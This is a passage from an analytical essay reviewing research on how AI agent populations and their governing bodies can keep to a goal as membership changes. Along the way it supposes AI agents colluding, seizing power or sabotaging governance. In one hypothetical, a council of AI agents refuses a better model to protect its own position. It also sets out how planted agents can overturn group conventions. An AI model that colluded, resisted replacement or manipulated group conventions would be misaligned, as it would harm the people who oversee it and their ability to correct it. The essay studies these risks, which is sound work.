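Copperhollow's software could also refuse invalid acts reliably because it could read the true state of the simulated world. Most governing bodies must infer what happened from evidence. In a separate set of runs with the original inhabitants, saboteurs weakened the mine at night and a tribunal had to explain the later collapses. Under its original rules, the tribunal blamed an innocent inhabitant in 44 of 107 cases. Adding a rule that preserved the reading from before a warning sign appeared cut this to four.

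When the researchers made that information available only half of the time, wrongful blame rose from four cases to 39 out of 102. The tribunal still reached as many verdicts as before, and one routine indicator of its health improved, so a governing body that watched only the verdicts would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

### Seven governments, three models

The rules in Copperhollow worked with very different agents partly because they required so little of them. Rules that organise how agents work together depend more on which agents are following them. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (April 2026), Fei, Guo and Xiao modelled teams of language-model agents on seven historical forms of government. They gave each team the same 23 office tasks, such as managing calendars and drafting emails, and repeated the test with three models.

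In the Tang Chinese form, a reviewer could send a plan back for revision before six ministries carried it out in parallel. The form based on Edo-period Japan let separate domains work independently and then combined their results. The Mongol, Soviet and Qin-Han Chinese forms passed work along a chain, the Athenian form used seven voters, and the US federal form had five points at which a reviewer could reject the work. The table gives the average task score.

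| Form of government | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | 31% | 22% | 64% |
| Tang China | 88% | 22% | 27% |
| Edo Japan | 84% | 12% | 88% |
| Qin-Han China | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| Athenian democracy | 68% | 13% | 58% |
| Soviet party-state | 62% | 9% | 63% |
| Mongol Empire | 59% | 67% | 46% |
| US federal | 43% | 13% | 51% |

Each row amounts to a test of complete replacement, since the rules stay the same while a different model fills every role. If an operator had chosen the Tang form for MiniMax agents and then switched to Gemini, the score would have fallen from 88% to 27%. A single Gemini agent with no government would have scored 64%.

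With Kimi, the reviewer caused the trouble by rejecting plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the 32-step limit without an approval. The same review loop had helped MiniMax agents correct their errors. The software has an optional guard that forces an approval after a set number of rejections, but this lets through work that the reviewer would have rejected.

These scores come from one run of each combination, and the gaps depend on the tasks. On a second set of 104 longer tasks, the best and worst forms of government were only 8 to 12 percentage points apart for any given model. The results show that a structure can depend heavily on the agents it was designed for, but they do not show whether any form of government preserves an emergent goal, because Fei and colleagues measured how well the teams completed assigned tasks.

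A governing body that expects to change models could choose a structure by its lowest score across models instead of its highest. On the first set of tasks, the Mongol form ranked first with only one model, but its lowest score was 46%, well above the lowest score of any other form. Fei and colleagues prefer to let the system select a new structure whenever the models or tasks change. The rules would then change too, and stability would depend on the criterion for choosing them and on whether anyone could gain control of the body that applies it.

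### Keeping the constraints and losing the goal

Copperhollow's inhabitants had a shared need for water as well as individual duties. At the end of the week, the institution judged from the ledger whether they had drawn enough. They had not in the three runs with normal inhabitants, and they did worse in the three runs with the most severely impaired inhabitants. All five invariants held in all six runs, but they would also have held if nobody had done anything all week.

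Even perfectly enforced rules therefore preserve a goal only if the consequences of an action depend on how it affects that goal. Sandholm's toll meets this condition because the goal is low total delay and the toll equals the delay a user imposes on others. The fines in the Cournot market meet it only to the extent that concentration and specialisation reveal collusion.

A supporter of constraints could reply that they protect the goal indirectly. Copperhollow's institution could detect the water shortage only because nobody could falsify the ledger. With a reliable record, a governing body could raise the payment for water until the inhabitants drew enough. The invariants would keep the record accurate, and the governing body would use it to adjust the payment to meet the goal.

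This design is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a population that agents freely join and leave. The governing body would also still have to choose what to measure. If agents earn money for each accepted draw of water, some may draw water that nobody needs, and the ledger would accurately record every draw. The governing body would have to reward an adequate supply instead of the number of draws, and it could do so only if it had recognized that the two can differ.

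Even a good measure and a good price don't change the agents' own aims. If collusion pays better than competition, the governing body has to keep detecting and fining newcomers who collude, for as long as the market exists. It could reduce this work by having the agents enforce the rules on their peers, but they would first need a reason to do so.

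## Can the agents pass the goal on among themselves?

Agents need a reason to enforce rules on one another, because the agent that punishes bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose ten agents fish in the same lake, and stopping a greedy one saves fish worth 5 units, or 0.5 for each agent. If the punisher loses 1 unit by stepping in, it does better to leave the job to another agent.

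### A rule chosen by vote

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can look after a shared resource of this kind. In each round, an agent decides how hard to fish. It then sees how a few randomly chosen peers have behaved and how well they are doing, and it can imitate the successful ones or give up some of its own payoff to punish a peer. Finally, every agent proposes a rule for the group, the agents vote, and all of them receive the text of the winning rule. The agents get no payoff table, so they have to learn from what happens.

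Some groups started with altruistic beliefs such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", some with selfish ones such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", and some with a mixture. The fish could grow back by at most 5% of the lake's capacity per round in the harsh setting and 15% in the rich setting. A run ended when the fish were nearly gone, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds. Gupta and colleagues compared seven models, with ten runs of each condition.

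In the harsh setting, the larger models lasted longer when they started out altruistic, but the smaller ones collapsed early whatever their starting beliefs. In the rich setting, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often reached round 50, and groups of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o agents typically lasted about 30 rounds. The GPT-4o groups hardly changed their target for fishing effort, while the DeepSeek groups adjusted theirs early and cautiously raised it after round 40. So the groups that kept revising their rule did better at preserving the lake and surviving. This is a reason for a governing body to care more about a rule's purpose than its wording.

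To find out what sustained cooperation, the researchers removed parts of the system and repeated the runs with three of the models. Groups that could neither see their peers' results nor vote lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Seeing peers' results without voting raised the average only to 17.6, perhaps because agents copied whoever had recently caught the most. Voting without seeing peers' results raised it to 27.1, and to 38.2 in groups that started out selfish. But voting alone did little for GPT-4o groups, which lasted 16.7 rounds on average, compared with 32.3 for groups of the other two models.

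None of these comparisons isolated the effect of punishment. The evidence for its effect comes from simulations of ten much simpler agents that followed fixed formulas. When Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off at step 15, cooperation declined and the agents used up the fish faster.

The experiment also provides little evidence about newcomers, because no agent ever joined and a run ended as soon as one starved. Gupta and colleagues leave population turnover to future work. A written rule should at least be easy to pass on, since a newcomer can read it on arrival. The newcomer would also get a vote straight away, before seeing what happens to a lake when everyone overfishes.

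### Learning a rule that nobody explains

Groups also have rules that they never write down. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a newcomer could learn such a rule. Two established agents, running on GPT-5-nano, discussed difficult exam questions with a newcomer running on a small model, Gemma 3 4B. The established agents followed an arbitrary rule, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, they answered "No response." instead of sharing their reasoning. The newcomer therefore got more questions right if it learned the rule.

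A newcomer that could only look back over the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the goal, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Using a Claude Sonnet model instead did not solve the problem. Newcomers did much better with an added component that compared their answers with the group's and revised them to fit. Success still varied widely with the type of rule and the model used for the component.

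Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal habits that the group did not enforce. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real rule best also tended to copy the most habits. One newcomer correctly noticed that answers had to contain a certain symbol, but concluded that they also needed a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish".

Young children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying has a disadvantage. To test whether the agents would also copy less, the researchers limited answers to 200 words and gave the established agents habits that used up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Newcomers still copied the habits. With the best model, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. The word limit also left less room for reasoning, so copying may not explain the whole drop.

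If every generation of newcomers behaved this way, one agent's habit could gradually come to look like a group rule, and the real rule could get lost among such habits. Wynn and colleagues tested only one newcomer at a time, so this remains a guess. Telling newcomers the rules would help, but only with rules that somebody has thought to write down.

### Rules that show whether anyone enforces rules

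A newcomer may know a rule without knowing whether the group punishes those who break it. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that apparently pointless rules can supply this information. The paper calls a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and silly if it doesn't, as with most dress codes.

Their example comes from the Awá people of Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers for their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke, although a cold arrow works too. One man makes unusually long arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him and leave him out of village life. Someone who saw this would learn that the group punishes rule-breakers without anyone having to be robbed or injured first.

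The model has groups of 100 agents, some of which always punish rule-breaking while the rest never do. In each encounter, one member is a potential victim and another is a bystander. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 unit if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses. Apart from what punishers lose by punishing, membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. Members don't know the true share of punishers, and can leave for good if they think it is too low.

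An agent that has in mind *a* punishers and *b* non-punishers estimates the share of punishers as

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

In a settled group, members start with *a* = 30 and *b* = 20, an estimate of 60%. Meeting one non-punisher lowers it to 59%. The researchers then made the members less confident by starting them with *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.8. The estimate is still 60%, but a single non-punisher now lowers it to 40%, so an agent may leave a good group after one unlucky encounter. A newcomer with little experience of the group has an estimate that shifts similarly easily.

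Silly rules give agents more chances to observe bystanders while nothing is at stake. If 90% of encounters involve silly rules, an agent sees ten bystanders in the time it would otherwise see one. About 75% of groups with that share of silly rules survived for 250 time steps after the shock, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules were less likely to survive, and those that did lost most of their members first.

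But punishers lose a small amount in every encounter by showing that they are punishers, so more rules mean larger losses. With 60% punishers, a member gains 0.2 on average as a victim under an important rule and nothing as a bystander, or 0.1 per important encounter overall. If there are nine silly encounters for each important one, a punisher takes the loss ten times for that 0.1, so membership stops being worthwhile once the loss exceeds 0.01 per encounter. Members who are already confident about enforcement learn nothing new from silly rules, so the extra encounters only add to their losses. In simulations with such members, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly at a loss of 0.02 per encounter, while groups with few silly rules kept their size.

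Silly rules also do not protect a group whose enforcement has decayed. When only 40% of members were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed faster, because members learned sooner that enforcement was weak. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as an advantage because the members were better off leaving, but a governing body that wanted above all to keep the group together might not.

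In these simulations members could leave but nobody could join, so the benefit to newcomers is an inference. A follow-up, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), gives it some support. It studies agents that learn by trial and error and finds that silly rules help them learn both to enforce rules and to comply.

AI newcomers could also disrupt the mechanism. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a case where many artificial agents join a human group and ignore its silly rules, as self-driving cars might on a highway. The other members would then have fewer chances to see whether anyone still enforces the rules. A population of only AI agents might do better with a public log of past punishments, which would give newcomers the same information with less effort if they could trust it.

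### Agents with a fixed choice

A small number of agents that never change their behaviour can also carry a convention from one generation to the next. Griffiths and Anand (2012), in *The Impact of Social Placement of Non-Learning Agents on Convention Emergence*, added such agents to a population of 500 that learned from experience. The population settled on a convention sooner if the fixed agents all made the same choice, and later if they made different ones. When there were more than five or six fixed agents, they had more effect if they had many connections than if they were placed at random.

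*Manipulating convention emergence using influencer agents* (Franks, Griffiths and Jhumka, 2012) used a harder task. Each of 1,000 agents had a private vocabulary that matched ten words to ten meanings, so ten billion vocabularies were possible. Ordinary agents exchanged parts of their vocabularies and kept whatever worked best. The fixed agents all used the same ideal vocabulary, in which every word had its own meaning.

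With five fixed agents placed at random, their vocabulary, or one close to it, was the most common at the end of 46% of runs. This rose to 66% when they had the best-connected positions and fell to 20% when they had the worst-connected ones. Ten well-connected agents succeeded every time. A well-connected agent has more influence because more neighbours meet it directly and can then pass on what they learn.

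An opponent can use the same method. When Franks and colleagues gave 50 fixed agents the same poor vocabulary, the others did not adopt it, but fewer of them came to agree on any vocabulary. The largest group sharing one typically had 566 members, compared with 735 without interference. *Destabilising Conventions using Temporary Interventions* (Marchant, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) replaced a convention that was already established. This took 40 well-connected agents out of 1,000 in a network with a few highly connected hubs, and about 100 in a random network. The old convention recovered if the 40 left after 500 steps, but the new one remained dominant if they stayed for 1,000 before leaving.

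It is tempting to plant fixed agents as defenders too, but they may add less protection than one would expect. When ordinary agents copy the majority of their last five partners, an attacker needs about 16.5% of the population. If a share *d* of the population always keeps to the old word, the equation behind that figure becomes

*x* = *c* + (1 − *c* − *d*)*B*(*x*)

where *c* is the attackers' share, *x* is the new word's share of all choices, and *B*(*x*) is the chance that it has the majority in an agent's memory. Making 10% of the agents defenders raises the 16.5% only to about 18.4%, and making 20% of them defenders raises it to about 21.4%. The gain is small because ordinary agents in a settled group already use the old word nearly all the time, so replacing one with a defender changes little.

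Defenders are more useful after an attack. If the attackers win and then leave, a 20% share of defenders exceeds the 16.5% needed to overturn a convention, so the defenders can bring back the old word without help. With only 10%, the population would keep the new word. A governing body that wanted its convention to return after a defeat would therefore need enough defenders to overturn a convention by themselves.

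Fixed agents are the only mechanism in this section that has been tested while other agents came and went. In *Convention Emergence and Influence in Dynamic Topologies*, Marchant, Griffiths and Leeke (2015) let agents join and leave, and replaced any fixed agent that expired. A few well-placed fixed agents, present from the start, determined the convention in more than half of the runs. Replacing an established convention took far more fixed agents, and the researchers tested between 40 and 50.

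Giving expected lifetime as much weight as connections when choosing positions for the fixed agents made those agents markedly less effective. Repeatedly moving the fixed role to whichever agents were currently the best connected helped to change an established convention. An operator who chose its fixed agents only once would gradually lose influence as the network changed.

A governing body that runs the platform can usually see who interacts with whom, which gives it an advantage over an outsider. That advantage may not last if outsiders learn to place fixed agents with only a partial view of the network, a problem that *Limited Observations and Local Information in Convention Emergence* (Marchant and Griffiths, 2017) studies. It is also unclear how much harder an attack would be if the group punished dissent. Shymanski and colleagues list punishment among the features missing from their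 model of convention change.

These populations consisted of simple learning programs. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) points out that language-model agents get much of their behaviour from training and prompts. The exact numbers may therefore not apply to them. Position probably still matters, because Passaro and colleagues found the same effect in simulations based on language models.

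### New names and old reputations

Punishment and reputation work only if an agent's past follows it. Suppose that an agent can gain *g* by cheating once, that its future in the group is worth *E* if it is in good standing, and that a newcomer's future is worth *N*. If it can leave and return under a new name at no cost, cheating pays whenever

*g* > *E* − *N*

If the group treats newcomers as well as everyone else, *E* equals *N* and any gain from cheating is enough to make it worthwhile. The group can protect itself by treating newcomers worse, but it can't tell a returning cheat from an honest newcomer. With high turnover, many honest agents would be at a disadvantage at any given time.

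People face this problem too, but a new identity is harder for a person to get than for an AI agent. An operator can also build a good reputation with a careful model, then replace it with a less careful one under the same name. The group would still trust the name, even though a different agent was using it.

Törnberg therefore wants to hold identifiable people or organisations responsible for the agents they run, with records of what each agent did and which model it used. An operator could then be fined even after the agent had disappeared. But operators could change names too, so this would work only if doing so were much harder for them than for their agents.

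### Newcomers who start with nothing

*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) proposes a scheme that does not depend on fines, because an agent can escape a fine by leaving. In its example, agents post content to a website and must not post anything abusive or copyrighted. Each post costs one token. Agents that are short of tokens volunteer to check new posts and earn several tokens for finding a bad one.

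Suppose one post in five accidentally breaks the rules. The reward for finding one is then five tokens, so a check earns one token on average, enough for one post. The reward comes from other agents chosen at random, which keeps the total number of tokens constant. This matters because agents with plenty of tokens have no reason to check posts, and agents with none cannot post. If the population grows or shrinks, every agent's balance is multiplied by the same factor to keep the average at its target.

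Newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent that returns under a new name can't post until it has checked other agents' posts or happened to receive a token from someone else. If newcomers started with two tokens, an agent could make two posts without checking anything, leave, and return under a new name with two more.

Alechina and colleagues proved that a large population of sufficiently patient agents can catch every bad post when breaches are accidental. They also proved that this is impossible when breaches are deliberate. If the agents caught every breach, nobody would attempt one, so agents would gain nothing by checking and would stop, which would make breaches worthwhile again.

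The scheme therefore tolerates a few bad posts. If a bad post is worth four times as much as a good one, the system checks 75% of posts. A bad post then gets through a quarter of the time, so on average it is worth no more than a good one. If the designer accepts breaches in 1% of posts and the actual rate rises to 2%, the system checks 87.5% until the rate falls again. This deterrent does not depend on reputation, so it works equally well on new agents.

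The rule for newcomers stops an agent from using one name after another, but an operator could still run a thousand copies of an agent at once under different names. Each poster pays its token to an agent chosen at random, so idle copies would collect some of these payments without checking any posts. A single malicious agent could also disrupt the basic version by lying about the token balances, although Alechina and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that would prevent this.

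Törnberg suggests a similar system for a scientific journal for AI agents, in which operators earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them to submit their own. Giving credits for every adequate review avoids the need for a steady supply of bad papers, but it also rewards superficial reviews and collusion between reviewers. To counter this, Törnberg proposes that others review the reviews.

### What each mechanism needs

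| Mechanism | What agents must remember or look up | Does it need lasting identities? | Who has to be willing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted rule with peer punishment | The current rule and peers' recent behaviour | Yes, if penalties are to last | Enough voters to keep the rule and enough agents to punish |
| Silly rules | How often bystanders punish | Only long enough for agents to recognise punishers | More than half of the members |
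| Fixed agents | What recent partners did | No | A small, well-connected minority |
| Tokens | Everyone's token balance | Only until an agent has spent its tokens | Volunteers, who work for tokens |

For a population whose members change quickly, fixed agents and tokens look the most promising, because neither depends on agents knowing one another for long or on most newcomers having good intentions. Tokens reward agents for looking for breaches of a known rule, but they would not help the group agree on a purpose. Fixed agents can spread a choice that nobody has written down, but the experiments involved choices that agents had no reason to resist. If newcomers gained more by abandoning the goal, a few fixed agents would probably not be enough to keep them pursuing it.

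Both also leave important decisions to someone outside the exchange among members. Someone has to choose which goal the fixed agents will promote and replace those agents when they leave, and someone has to decide what counts as a bad post and how many to tolerate. Agents can take over much of the daily work, including choosing monitors and keeping track of tokens, but a bad decision from outside would spread through the population as reliably as a good one.

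## What keeps the governing body itself on course?

A governing body can change as much as the population it governs. If its members come from that population, they will be replaced over time too. If its members are people, they may come to depend on the agents for advice, income or enforcement. Rules that have kept the agents working toward a goal do little to protect that goal once those in charge of the rules want something else.

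### Rules that survive a vote on themselves

A group that governs itself by voting may also be able to vote on its voting rules. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a constitution self-stable if the society would not vote to change it under the constitution's own rules. One of California's voting rules failed this test. Until 2000, school bond measures there needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could pass a ballot proposition that changed the requirement. That year, a proposition to lower it to 55% passed with 53.4% of the vote.

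In the model, *n* voters will face a choice between the status quo and a change, and the change passes if at least *s* of them support it. When they choose *s*, each voter *i* knows only the probability *p*ᵢ of wanting the change. Each voter gains 1 if their preferred side wins and nothing otherwise. The rule *s* is self-stable if no alternative rule has the support of *s* or more voters.

If *n* is odd and every voter has the same *p*, majority rule is the only self-stable rule, even if all the voters are almost certain to oppose change. For any split of the vote, each voter is more likely to be in the larger group than in the smaller one, so each wants the larger group to win.

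When voters differ, there may be no self-stable rule. In one example from Barberà and Jackson, three voters each want the change with probability 1/2, a fourth with probability 3/8 and a fifth with probability 3/16.

| Votes needed for a change | Voters who want a different rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | They raise it |
| 2 | The fourth and fifth | They raise it to 3 |
| 3 | The first three | They lower it to 2 |
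| 4 | All but the fifth | They lower it to 3 |
| 5 | All five | They lower it |

This group could go back and forth between two and three votes forever, even though its members and their views stay the same.

Many societies protect their voting rule by making it harder to change than ordinary laws. Barberà and Jackson proved that one such constitution is self-stable in every society. It uses majority rule for ordinary business and requires unanimity to change that rule. The rule survives because at least one voter always objects to moving the threshold away from a majority, whether up or down.

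A two-thirds requirement for amendments does not always keep a group from changing its voting rule. Suppose a group has 11 eager voters, who each support a proposed change with probability 0.99, and five cautious ones, who each support it with probability 0.01. The eager voters would like to lower the threshold for passing a change from nine votes to six, and they can, because they make up just over two thirds of the group. With ten eager voters and six cautious ones, the same constitution would be self-stable, so replacing one cautious voter with an eager one can make it unstable.

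Barberà and Jackson assume a fixed population, so with turnover a constitution has to pass the test again each time the membership changes. Unanimity always passes, but it lets a single hostile or faulty newcomer block every repair. Unanimity also protects only the voting rule, so nine of the 16 voters could still adopt a new goal as ordinary business unless the constitution requires a special vote to change the goal.

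### Refusing a change that everyone wants

Voters in this model compare two rules without considering what further changes the new rule might lead to. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, study people who do consider those later changes. In their framework, each state of a society determines who has power, and those people choose the next state. In a club, for example, the current members decide whom to admit, and the newcomers then vote on later admissions.

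An example with three states and invented payoffs illustrates the result. The founders of a group hold power in state *a* and could move to state *b*, where the newcomers would have a majority.

| State | Who decides | Founders' payoff per round | Newcomers' payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Founders | 1 | 0 |
| *b* | Newcomers | 2 | 1 |
| *c* | Newcomers | 0 | 2 |

Once in *b*, the newcomers would move to *c* and stay there. The founders therefore get 2 for one round and nothing afterwards if they choose *b*, but 1 in every round if they stay at *a*. Let *δ* be the value they place on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Staying is then worth 1/(1 − *δ*), which is more than 2 if *δ* is above one half. So patient founders stay at *a*, although every member of the group would prefer *b*.

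The founders stay at *a* only because *b* would not last, so the long life of *a* does not show that anyone likes it. If they could make *b* permanent, for instance by requiring unanimity for any further change, they would move there at once. Adding a fourth state can also make *b* last. If *c* led to a state that the newcomers disliked, patient newcomers would stop at *b*, and the founders could safely move there.

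A council of older AI agents might refuse to admit a better model in order to protect its own position, even if the council would do better work with the model's help. The refusal could look like loyalty to the original goal. An operator could tell the two motives apart by guaranteeing the council's position and seeing whether it still refused.

### A coalition against the strongest agent

Voting rules do not restrain an agent that can take control without winning a vote. Hendrycks therefore proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI agents formed to stop any one of them from exploiting the rest or seizing power. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who described a collective with a monopoly on legitimate force. Hendrycks also draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human groups resist domination by uniting against their strongest members. Weapons make this easier,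 because a weak person with a pistol can defeat a strong one.

Hendrycks gives several conditions for this to work. No agent can be stronger than all the others combined. Developers must build the infrastructure for open cooperation among agents with different objectives early, because unsafe designs are hard to remove later. The internet, for example, began as an academic tool built without security in mind, and decades of patches have not fully secured it. The coalition must also not become fully independent of people, or it may turn against them.

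Turnover can break the condition about strength. A hundred equally strong agents can restrain any one of themselves, but not a newcomer more than a hundred times as strong as each of them, or 101 copies of one agent acting together. Hendrycks concedes that power is often highly concentrated, and that AI systems may have so few vulnerabilities that weak agents have nothing like a pistol to use against strong ones.

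Hendrycks also concedes that collusion by the cooperating agents against humans would be catastrophic, but still finds it plausible that a group with differing goals would be less dangerous than a single powerful AI. Much depends on whether the goals actually differ. Nearly all the agents of July 2026 were copies of one model, and hundreds joined the same attack. If turnover gradually filled the coalition with copies of a single model, the coalition would lose its main protection against collusion.

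Keeping the coalition dependent on people may be the hardest condition to meet, because people will have little to offer advanced AI systems in return. Hendrycks gives coral and algae as a natural example of an unequal partnership that lasts. Coral shelters the algae and can receive up to 90% of the organic material they produce, but it also supplies compounds they need. Developers could create a need artificially by building AI systems that work properly only if people are doing well. Hendrycks expects evolutionary pressure to eventually produce systems that get around this dependence, so it might only delay the problem.

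Even a coalition that meant well might govern badly, as two simulations illustrate. Both used Concordia, a software library for simulating groups of agents, and the agents were given only lawful and cooperative objectives. In the first, 12 agents ran a digital economy, with separate agents drafting rules, settling disputes and detecting fraud. Within two steps, one agent reported signs of tampering with the time stamps in an audit trail, and a phishing campaign was under way to steal keys through the engineers on call.

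In the second simulation, agents ran the ministries and agencies of a national government. The tax authority's findings conflicted with those of a whistleblower under the data protection authority's protection, and decisions stopped. A leaked recording then set off protests that kept investigators away from evidence at a port. The police moved officers from escorting the investigators to controlling the crowd, which left further gaps in the evidence.

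This is very weak evidence that well-meaning governing agents turn to sabotage. There were only two simulations, and they differed in many ways, so they cannot show what caused the trouble. Concordia's design comes from tabletop role-playing games, in which a game master describes what happens in the world. A language model in that role may add sabotage because stories about investigations often contain it. The agents in the second simulation also discovered that the central message archive had been corrupt since before the crisis, which sounds more like a plot twist than a result of anything they decided. The deadlock is somewhat more informative because it arose without a saboteur, while both authorities were doing their jobs.

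### When institutions no longer need people

Human institutions have had more than good intentions to keep them on course. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's work. People influence these systems explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly because the systems cannot function without their work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which limits how much it can harm them. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders.

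A calculation with invented numbers shows how the implicit influence could fade. Suppose that a government collects 30% of national output in tax, that people produce 60% of that output, and that they would produce a fifth less without public schools. Closing the schools would cut output by 12% and tax revenue by 3.6% of output. If the schools cost 3% of output, even a government that cares only about revenue will keep them open. But if AI systems take over most of the work and people produce only 10% of output, closing the schools would cut tax revenue by 0.6% of output, which is less than the schools cost. Such a government would then keep them open only if someone could make it pay for them.

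Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Their governments depend less on citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, autocratic governments needed to invest in education and the rule of law. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as a substantial cause of the transition to democracy two generations later.

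On this argument, people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Firms and states that kept people in charge would fall behind competitors that did not. Companies that grew rich from automation could then use the money to influence the laws that might have restrained them. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing laws meant. A human board in charge of a large population of agents could end up in the same position, with full formal authority and no way to use it except through the agents.

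Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas new technologies have usually provoked conflict and organised resistance. People also respond to what they expect to happen. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect to lose control to AI could set off a political upheaval long before any loss occurs.

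Kulveit and colleagues give some attention to resistance. They argue that AI surveillance could help a state stop protests before they have any effect, and that a strike gives workers little leverage if AI systems can replace them. Jedlička's argument is therefore most persuasive about the early stages, when institutions still need people and a strike or a mass refusal to pay taxes can still hurt them. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which also suggests that the outcome is not automatic. Explicit controls may last if they are strong before institutions stop depending on people.

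Another objection is that the argument depends on misaligned AI without saying so. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, and that this constraint will disappear once AI makes human labour obsolete. But it holds that the paths to disempowerment still rely on misaligned AI, and it treats AI systems that deliberately seek power as a much greater concern. If everyone had a loyal and competent AI adviser, the advisers could warn people that their institutions were drifting, and people could change course.

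*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that such advisers would help only at the margin, because states and corporations also have goals and could use AI to pursue them. A loyal adviser might also tell its user that the government needs a complete overhaul but be unable to bring one about. This shows that loyalty to individuals is not sufficient, but it doesn't show that people would lose. That depends on whether AI strengthens individuals more than the organisations they are trying to control.

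### Should the purpose be fixed at all?

If human influence could fade in this way, people have a reason to secure their authority over the agents' purposes while they still have it, because they may be unable to regain it by voting. If the agents could revise their own purpose, any change in their number, composition or habits could also affect that purpose. Törnberg adds that experiments can show whether a population keeps to an objective but not whether the objective is legitimate. Someone has to make that judgment and answer for it to the people it affects.

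One reason to allow revision is that the original purpose may be wrong. Enforcing the token market's payment rule more firmly, for example, would only have produced wrong answers more reliably. A purpose can also be right when people choose it and wrong later. Kulveit and colleagues note that human societies have produced outcomes that people now find abhorrent. If those societies had been able to make their purposes permanent, those outcomes would have lasted longer.

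The same history also supports entrenchment, because governments have revoked basic rights within a few years. A temporary majority may discard a good purpose if the governing body revises too readily, but a body that never revises may keep a bad purpose indefinitely. AI agents could enforce that bad purpose even if few humans supported it. Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly about which mistake is easier to correct.

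Törnberg's seven principles for designing AI institutions are meant to combine firm authority with revision. The main example is a scientific journal run by AI agents.

| Principle | Problem | Possible rule for the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Agents use shared resources without giving anything back | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others |
| Accountable authority | Decision-makers become biased, or outsiders capture them | Editors must perform well to keep their powers, and authors can appeal |
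| Separate functions | One decision has to serve conflicting purposes | Reviewers judge soundness, and others decide how much attention a paper deserves |
| Independent views | Agents built on the same model share its errors | Reviewers use different models and record their views before seeing anyone else's |
| Criticism and correction | Agents quickly build on one another's mistakes | The journal rewards replications and successful challenges |
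| Human direction | A capable group serves the wrong purpose | People set the research goals, and agents choose the methods |
| Learning and adaptation | Rules have effects that nobody intended | Researchers compare alternative rules and revise them under human oversight |

The last two principles bear directly on the dispute. People decide on purposes and acceptable risks, and the rules for pursuing those purposes can change as evidence comes in. Törnberg bases this division on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between rules about who has authority and rules that govern everyday actions. Törnberg also wants institutions to include ways of revising the purposes, but leaves that decision to people.

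This is a sensible division, and it fits the result that a voting rule lasts longer if it is harder to change than ordinary laws. But a revised rule can change the purpose in practice. Suppose people set the goal of curing a disease, and the journal rewards agents for validated progress towards it. If a revision then counts a promising result in mice as progress, agents may stop working on treatments for people, even though the official goal is the same. To keep control of the purpose, people would have to recognise and approve every change to what counts as success.

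Keeping the governing body on course would be hard if agents drafted the revisions and wrote the reports on how well the old rules had worked. Törnberg warns that agents may develop informal conventions and hierarchies that bypass the formal rules, and wants people to monitor for them. But if people do the monitoring through other agents, they depend on the population they are supposed to direct. The principles include independent reviewers and appeals, which would help if the reviewers ran on different models and reported to people outside the institution.

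Törnberg bases the principles on research into human institutions and presents them as hypotheses to test. MoltJournal, an experimental journal that Törnberg designed and runs, applies five of them, those on contributions, authority, functions, independence and correction. It has a public log of decisions and a machine-readable constitution. It does not apply the principles on human direction and institutional learning, so it does not yet test whether people can hold a purpose steady while the rules around it change.
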